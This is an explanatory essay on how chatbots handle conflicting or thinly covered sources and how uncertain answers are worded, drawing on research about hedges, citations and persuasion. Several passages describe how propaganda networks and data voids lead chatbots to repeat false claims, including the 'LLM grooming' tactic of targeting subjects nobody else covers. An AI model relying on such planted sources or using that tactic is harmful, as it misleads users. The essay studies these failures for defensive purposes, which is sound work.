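The models hardly ever mentioned the conflict. With the shortest texts, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 of its answers. With the longest, it gave both names 13 times. This was partly because the instructions were to give "only the full name". When Östling and Kurfalı removed that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of its answers for the shortest texts. It still didn't mention most of the conflicts, even though each text was only about two pages long.

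The language of the texts determined which name a model gave in less than 10% of cases. When it did, models favoured all the other languages over Russian, at every text length. They had no comparable trouble finding a name when all the texts were in Russian, so poor reading of Russian doesn't explain the bias. They tended to favour Chinese with the longest texts, and favoured English over German and Turkish with the shortest. Models built in China had broadly similar preferences to those built in Western countries.

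Several models also tended to prefer articles in the language of the question. Two people who ask the same thing in German and Turkish could therefore get different names from the same articles, without learning that the articles disagree. This might help a Hausa speaker if the Hausa page is the better source, but none of the five languages in the experiment is low-resource. Most of the models were also small, and those that can reason at length used their lowest reasoning setting. A current chatbot might therefore notice more conflicts.

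### Invented terms as a test

Testing models on obscure subjects is hard because someone has to know the right answers. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about things that don't exist, so any answer that describes them must be wrong. A program combined pieces of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". It discarded any that appeared in a collection of over two trillion words and word pieces from the web, books and academic papers.

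Models did better when a question left open whether the thing existed. Six widely used open models wrongly accepted the invented names 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. For invented technical terms, the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 2.8% and 35.0%. Someone asking about an unfamiliar organization or disease could therefore first ask, as a separate question, whether it exists.

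To see whether the test predicts behaviour on real subjects, Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about rare terms, which appeared at most 15 times in the collection, and common terms, which appeared at least 500 times. They calculated how often each model declined each type of question. The rates for invented and rare terms had a correlation of 0.755, compared with 0.322 for invented and common terms. A straight-line relationship with the rate for invented terms therefore accounts for 57% of the variation in the rate for rare terms and 10% for common terms.

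A developer could therefore use invented terms to find out which models, and which kinds of question, are likely to cause problems with rare subjects. The test can't show whether a particular answer about a rare disease is correct. A model that declines too much can also score well, and some of the models that did best also declined more questions about real things. Declining doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Among 64 responses that Jung and Gonen checked by hand, 11 correctly declined but added false information about something related.

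The models in these tests had no web search. Jung and Gonen observed that chatbots with search often recognize an invented term because the search finds nothing. But a search may also find nothing about a real village clinic that has no web page. A model that treats an empty search as proof may then tell local people that the clinic they use doesn't exist.

### Who fills a data void?

A search that returns a few bad pages and nothing to contradict them is more difficult to handle than an empty result, which is at least easy to recognize. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes this problem for search engines. Its example of a lasting void is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 people. Most of the top results were pages that weather, property and directory websites generate automatically for every town. A misleading new website could easily have reached the first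 page because it would have had so little competition.

A void can also suddenly matter to millions of people. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas community, before a gunman attacked its church in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had linked the killer to Antifa, a far-left movement, knowing search engines had little else to show. Newsweek then ran the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search engines cut off the end of the headline, so it appeared to confirm the rumour.

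Propagandists can also invent a phrase that nobody else has used and encourage people to search for it. Golebiewski and boyd argue that someone has to publish good information on the subject, because new bad pages can easily replace any that are deleted.

State media can fill gaps in published information more in one language than in another. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports NewsGuard's test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of their English answers and 33% of their Mandarin ones. For claims about Taiwan, the figures were 33% and 38%. When asked in Mandarin whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said yes and cited Xinhua, although it had rejected the claim in English.

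Lin and Blachez suggest that Chinese state media dominate because the international press reports little local news from Taiwan. This can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan has a large Mandarin-language press. The chatbots' searches may have missed it or given it too little weight. Three of the 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English, and ten claims are too few to measure the gap between the languages precisely.

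### The Pravda network

Researchers disagree about how much propagandists can gain by publishing for chatbots instead of people. Most of the argument concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network does no original reporting and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

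In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time in a NewsGuard test. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of their answers and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Sadeghi and Blachez said the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concluded that it was deliberately trying to influence chatbots, a tactic that others call "LLM grooming".

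*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found much less. In April 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, while the rest presented the site as one of several "conflicting reports".

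The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing the full set. Their own set included five of NewsGuard's questions, five about very specific claims found on Pravda sites, and three about well-known falsehoods that the press had already debunked. Almost all citations to Pravda came from the obscure questions. They conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly when they find nothing better, and that missing information is a greater problem than manipulation.

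The evidence from Alyukov and colleagues shows that the risk is concentrated in thinly covered subjects, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to target subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce the same pattern of citations. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. The remedies for data voids and manipulation are compatible, since developers can exclude known propaganda sites from search results while news organizations and public bodies publish better information.

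A newer test, which NPR reported in August 2026, gives some reassurance about claims that fact-checkers have already examined. Six chatbots with web access answered 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. The chatbots also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, although the test was lenient towards the engines, counting a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story.

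The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few summaries.

NPR asked its questions in English about stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, so the questions did not test what happens when no reliable source exists. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that he had found AI tools less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. His finding is consistent with both sides of the Pravda dispute.

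### A clinic in a small district

Suppose a father in a rural district of northern Nigeria asks a chatbot, in Hausa, whether the local clinic will vaccinate children this Saturday. The clinic has no website. A search finds three pages:

- a three-year-old list from the state health ministry, which gives the clinic's hours as Monday to Friday
- an automatically generated English directory page, which describes the clinic as "open 24 hours"
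- a post from Tuesday by a local radio station, announcing vaccinations at the clinic this Saturday

By abstaining, the model would avoid giving a false answer, but the father might miss the session or walk for two hours to find out. Abstaining makes more sense if the model can also give him the clinic's phone number.

It could instead rely on national or English sources. These work well for questions with the same answer across the country, such as which vaccines a child needs at nine months, but poorly for this Saturday's hours. The ministry's list is official but old, and the directory may never have had information about the clinic. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred government sources to all others, so a similar model might choose the list and wrongly tell the father that the clinic will be closed.

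The radio station has no national reputation, but it is close to the clinic, and its listeners would complain if they made the journey for nothing. Suppose the chance of a Saturday session is only 20%, or odds of 0.25, based on the weekday hours on the ministry's list. If the station would announce a session with probability 0.6 when there is one and 0.03 when there isn't one, its post multiplies the odds by 20, to 5, which is a probability of 83%. If a resident also comments that the nurse told her about the session, and her comment is three times as likely if the session is real, the probability rises to 94%. If she is only repeating the post, it stays at 83%.

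These figures are invented, but they show how one well-placed local source can outweigh an official one. Even if a wasted journey did three times as much harm as a successful one did good, the threshold for answering would be 75%, and the model should pass on the announcement. Its answer could be:

The local radio station announced on Tuesday that the clinic will vaccinate children this Saturday. I found no announcement from the clinic, and a three-year-old state list gives only weekday hours. I suggest calling the clinic before you travel.

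This tells the father who made the claim and when, what the model could not find, and which source contradicts the claim. If the model searched only in English, it should say so, because finding nothing in English is weak evidence that nothing exists in Hausa. It should also say when it is applying a national rule to a local case, so he can ask whether the clinic follows that rule.

The same radio station would be a much weaker source on a land dispute. Suppose two families claim a field and the station has interviewed one of them. That family's elders may know the field's history better than anyone, but they have an interest in the outcome, and relatives who support them probably heard the story from them. Applying a rule from elsewhere is also risky. *Place Matters* (2025) points out that laws often vary down to the province or county, so a model that knows the law in one place may not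 know it in another.

A wrong answer could also lead someone to build on the field or try to evict the other family. The model should therefore report what each side claims, mention if it has found only one side's account, and name the court, land office or customary council that could decide. It shouldn't estimate who owns the field from how many people support each family.

### Places without recognized institutions

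A rule that allows only official bodies and well-known news organizations might keep out some bad sources, but it would also silence places that have neither. It would exclude the radio station's post and keep the outdated list. Where the government is a party to a dispute, the rule could leave the government's account as the only one a model may use. Local outlets would then reach fewer people, which would make it harder for them to become recognized.

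This objection is a good reason not to judge sources by reputation alone, but a looser standard can also harm people. According to Axios, about 40 of the Pravda network's sites use domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. A model that relied on any site with a local name could end up repeating propagandists who claim to report on those regions instead of the people who live there.

It is better to judge a source by how it could know the answer and what would happen to it if it were wrong. A model can check whether an outlet names its staff, covered ordinary local matters before the dispute began, does its own reporting, and is known to people in the area. The Pravda sites only republish, so they would fail at least the check for original reporting. But these checks will get weaker as AI makes convincing local stories easier to produce, and they may wrongly exclude a new outlet or an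 anonymous witness who has good reason to fear the authorities.

The standard of evidence can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. One local post is enough to report a clinic's Saturday hours if the model cites the post. An accusation that a named nurse stole vaccines needs much stronger evidence, whether it comes from a village radio station or a national newspaper. If a model has only one unconfirmed account of something serious, it can tell the user that the account exists, without naming the person involved, and suggest who could investigate.

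Rules about sources can't supply information that nobody has published. If the health ministry put current clinic hours on a simple web page in Hausa, a model wouldn't need to choose between an old list and a radio post. People may never publish a full record of land disputes and much other local knowledge, so a model will often have to refer the user to someone nearby.

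## How should an uncertain answer be worded?

A model may correctly estimate that its answer has a 60% chance of being right and still mislead a reader who takes the answer as certain. Experiments show that ordinary chatbot answers convey little of the model's uncertainty, and that some common remedies, such as standing warnings and lists of links, don't help much.

### What readers think a model knows

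In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They calculated the confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o from token probabilities. They showed 122 people the models' answers with the usual explanations, but without confidence percentages, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

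The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates scored about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. On multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Another 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident in an answer when its opening was more certain or its explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Three paragraphs of background around a doubtful death toll may therefore make the number more convincing.

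Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. There, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but readers' own answers to the questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, readers agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognize a doubtful answer but had no better one. People who ask about an unsettled fact are often in the same position, so a hedge is more useful with a next step, such as a phone number or the time of the next official briefing.

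An unhedged answer can also remove doubts readers would otherwise have. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions and a model for which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong.

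In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could ask it for advice. In another, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones made them somewhat more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. The experiments didn't vary how the advice was worded, so they don't show whether a hedge would have preserved people's doubts.

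### Do hedges improve decisions?

An early experiment suggested that they can. In *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three groups also saw answers based on Microsoft's Copilot, and half of those answers were wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge.

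| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half began "I'm not sure, but…" or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half began "It's unclear, but…" or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge differed significantly from the unhedged answers, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. The choice between them should depend on what is true, since "I'm not sure" describes the model's own limits and "It's unclear" suggests that nobody knows.

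Kim, Liao and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. People who saw first-person hedges were about equally accurate on both. The gain therefore seems to have come from general caution, which helped because the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right 95% of the time, the same caution might have led people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

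Newer experiments have found smaller benefits or none. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

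Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. Highlighting individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the unmarked words looked safe. Percentages for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but also reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%. Some people may have relied on the percentages instead of checking. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's ordinary estimates, which can be too high for wrong answers, so better estimates might have helped more.

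The largest of these experiments, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), found that confidence labels had little effect on how accurate people thought an answer was. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low confidence at 3.62. When they learned whether the answer was right, trust fell further on average after a high-confidence label than after a low one. Participants rated only one screenshot and had nothing at stake, so the results may not reflect what people do when they need an answer.

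Some confidence displays lower trust even when the model is confident. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested colour highlighting as part of an experiment with 4,927 Americans. Orange marked text the AI had low confidence in, and green marked text it had high confidence in. People trusted highlighted answers less than plain ones, whether the colours showed low or high confidence. Perhaps the colours reminded people that AI makes mistakes but didn't make clear which parts to doubt.

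Explaining the uncertainty doesn't necessarily change how people respond. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Adding an explanation of its uncertainty did not change their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI. An explanation can still be worth giving because it lets a reader check whether the doubt is justified.

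### Words and numbers

In 1951 a US intelligence report described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst who had worked on the report, later said he had meant a chance of about 65%. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

Phrases such as "a good chance" have no fixed values, so readers infer them from the context. A "good chance" of rain suggests a higher probability in a wet city than in a desert, and one of surviving an operation may mean 95% to the surgeon and 70% to the patient. Small differences in wording may matter too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after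 "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The listed figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" could not.

Intelligence agencies now assign ranges to their terms. The US scale, from a 2015 directive, is:

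| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also bars analysts from putting a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. In the CIA's view of COVID-19's origin, for example, "low confidence" described the evidence rather than the probability.

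A scale of probability terms helps only readers who know it, and institutions use different ones. A US intelligence analyst can call a 60% chance "likely", but the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses the word only for probabilities of at least 66%. A 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues found that people in 24 countries typically took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought their readings closer to the intended meaning. A chatbot could do the same by writing "likely (about 70%)".

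People can also misread numbers. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A model can prevent much of this confusion by giving the number as the chance that a specific claim is true. "There is about a 70% chance that more than ten people died" is clearer than "Confidence: 70%".

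Such openness can reduce trust, which may worry developers. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, percentages earned slightly less initial trust than labels saying "high" or "low". But *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, and less than saying in words that the figure was uncertain.

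This evidence counts against OpenAI's 2025 advice that models should avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. The advice keeps conversation natural and avoids false precision, which is a risk when nobody has checked the model's calibration on similar questions. But when someone has to decide whether to travel or take a drug, a rounded number or a range is more useful than "probably".

### Warnings on every answer

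Many chatbots display a notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it appears next to right and wrong answers alike, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

Hedging can help readers judge which answers to trust if a model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of questions, and hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A hedged answer then has a 67% chance of being wrong, and an unhedged answer has about a 5% chance. If the model hedged every answer, a hedged answer would have a 20% chance of being wrong, and the hedge would not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

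General warnings may still correct an exaggerated view of AI. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which disclaimers about language models' limitations reduced excessive trust. But a reader who becomes more sceptical of every answer will also reject more good ones.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how misplaced hedges affect people's acceptance of an AI's contributions. When the researchers hedged all of the wrong contributions and none of the right ones, acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the right ones hardly changed. In a more realistic system, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong contributions. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% where this system hedged right contributions and from 57% to 41% where it hedged wrong ones, though the second drop was not statistically significant. A model that hedges everything would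 mistakenly hedge every right answer.

### Citations

A citation should let readers check a claim, so the cited page must support it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) examined four AI search services and found that only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied, and only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Those services are long out of date, but sourcing was still the most common serious problem when European broadcasters evaluated chatbots' news answers in 2025.

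Few readers would notice a bad citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in its answers, which came with no citations, one or five. Participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and holding the mouse over a citation to see the web address counted as checking.

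People may also believe they have read sources that they never opened. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it.

Li and Aral found that adding references made people trust AI search results more, and that broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, one citation raised trust as much as five, but random citations taken from other people's questions earned less trust than relevant ones. The findings on invented and random citations are compatible if readers can spot a link unrelated to their question but not an invented one that looks plausible.

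A developer therefore can't use readers' trust to judge whether citations are good, and has to check that each cited page supports the claim beside it. The model can make checking easier by quoting the sentence it relied on. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred such excerpts because reading them takes less effort than opening a page. If three articles repeat one AFP report, the answer should cite AFP once.

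### "Check for yourself"

Many cautious answers end with advice to look the matter up, which can backfire on unsettled questions. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, most of them within three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles.

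In the first experiment, people encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true than people who weren't. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly rated it false or misleading, 17.6% switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true switched the other way. The effect persisted when other people judged the same articles three to six months later.

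The quality of the search results probably explains much of this. In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded what Google showed each person. Belief in false articles rose among people who saw unreliable sites but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The search terms mattered too. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did.

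Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, especially those from less reputable outlets, so the advice to search isn't simply harmful. Searching can also reduce belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, the average credibility score that 104 people gave misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched online. One of Aslett and colleagues' experiments also concerned COVID-19 and found that searching increased false beliefs, so the subject alone doesn't explain the different result. But the YouTube viewers already doubted the videos before they searched, and the articles in the other study were only a few days old.

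A model should tell people where to look or whom to ask. "The electoral commission will publish the count on Friday" is better than "please verify this information". If no such source exists, the model can suggest neutral search terms that don't repeat a rumour's phrases.

### Readers who distrust institutions

Someone who thinks the World Health Organization hides the truth about vaccines won't be reassured by its finding of no link between vaccines and autism. A model can instead describe the evidence, such as the large Danish study of the MMR vaccine. The reader still has to trust the researchers and their records, but can raise a specific objection, for example about how doctors diagnosed autism, and the model can respond.

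Experiments suggest that an AI can weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory by addressing their own reasons for it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still present two months later. Belief fell even among people who considered it important to their identity.

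In a follow-up, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence. This suggests that evidence caused most of the effect, rather than politeness or attention. However, no group was told only which institutions rejected the theory, so the research didn't directly test evidence against authority. Even after a 20% reduction, many people still believed much of what they had before.

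In these conversations, the model's task was to argue for a conclusion that the researchers considered well established. An unsettled question has no such conclusion, and a persuasive model could lead readers towards a false one. Marcoccia and colleagues cite several studies in which language models were persuasive even when they conveyed misinformation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested political persuasion on nearly 77,000 people. Models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A model should therefore respond to a reader's reasons with evidence, but not try to win the argument.

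The answer should also concede what the reader has right. For example, it can agree that researchers have studied some vaccines more thoroughly than others. It can then cite a source that has no stake in the conclusion or that the reader already trusts. For someone who trusts the current CDC but not the WHO, the most useful fact may be that the CDC still acknowledges, on its revised page, strong evidence against a link between the MMR vaccine and autism.

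### One answer, rewritten

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the mayor whose resignation three local news sites have reported. It might reply:

Multiple sources report that the mayor has resigned following a scandal. AI can make mistakes, so please check official sources.

"Multiple sources" suggests independent confirmation, which the model doesn't have. The warning would be the same for any question, and the obvious official source, the town hall, won't comment. The first step is to separate what is known from what others have reported:

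Three local news sites report that the mayor has resigned. The town hall has not confirmed or denied it.

This is accurate, but a reader may still assume that three reports settle the matter. The second step is to add a probability and its basis:

I think there is about a 50% chance that she has resigned, because the two later reports may be copies of the first.

The figure comes from the earlier calculation, in which each later site had an even chance of having copied its story. If the model can't tell how likely copying is, it could say "somewhere between 35% and 75%", which covers both three copies and three independent reports. The third step is to say what would change the estimate:

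A statement from the mayor or the council's minutes would settle it. If one of the later sites cites its own source, I would consider a resignation more likely.

The full answer is about four times as long as the original, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that length alone can make an answer more convincing. The model should therefore leave out the history of the scandal unless the person asks. For someone who is only curious, one sentence may be enough: "There's about a 50% chance she has resigned, because three local sites report it but may share one source, and the town hall hasn't confirmed it."
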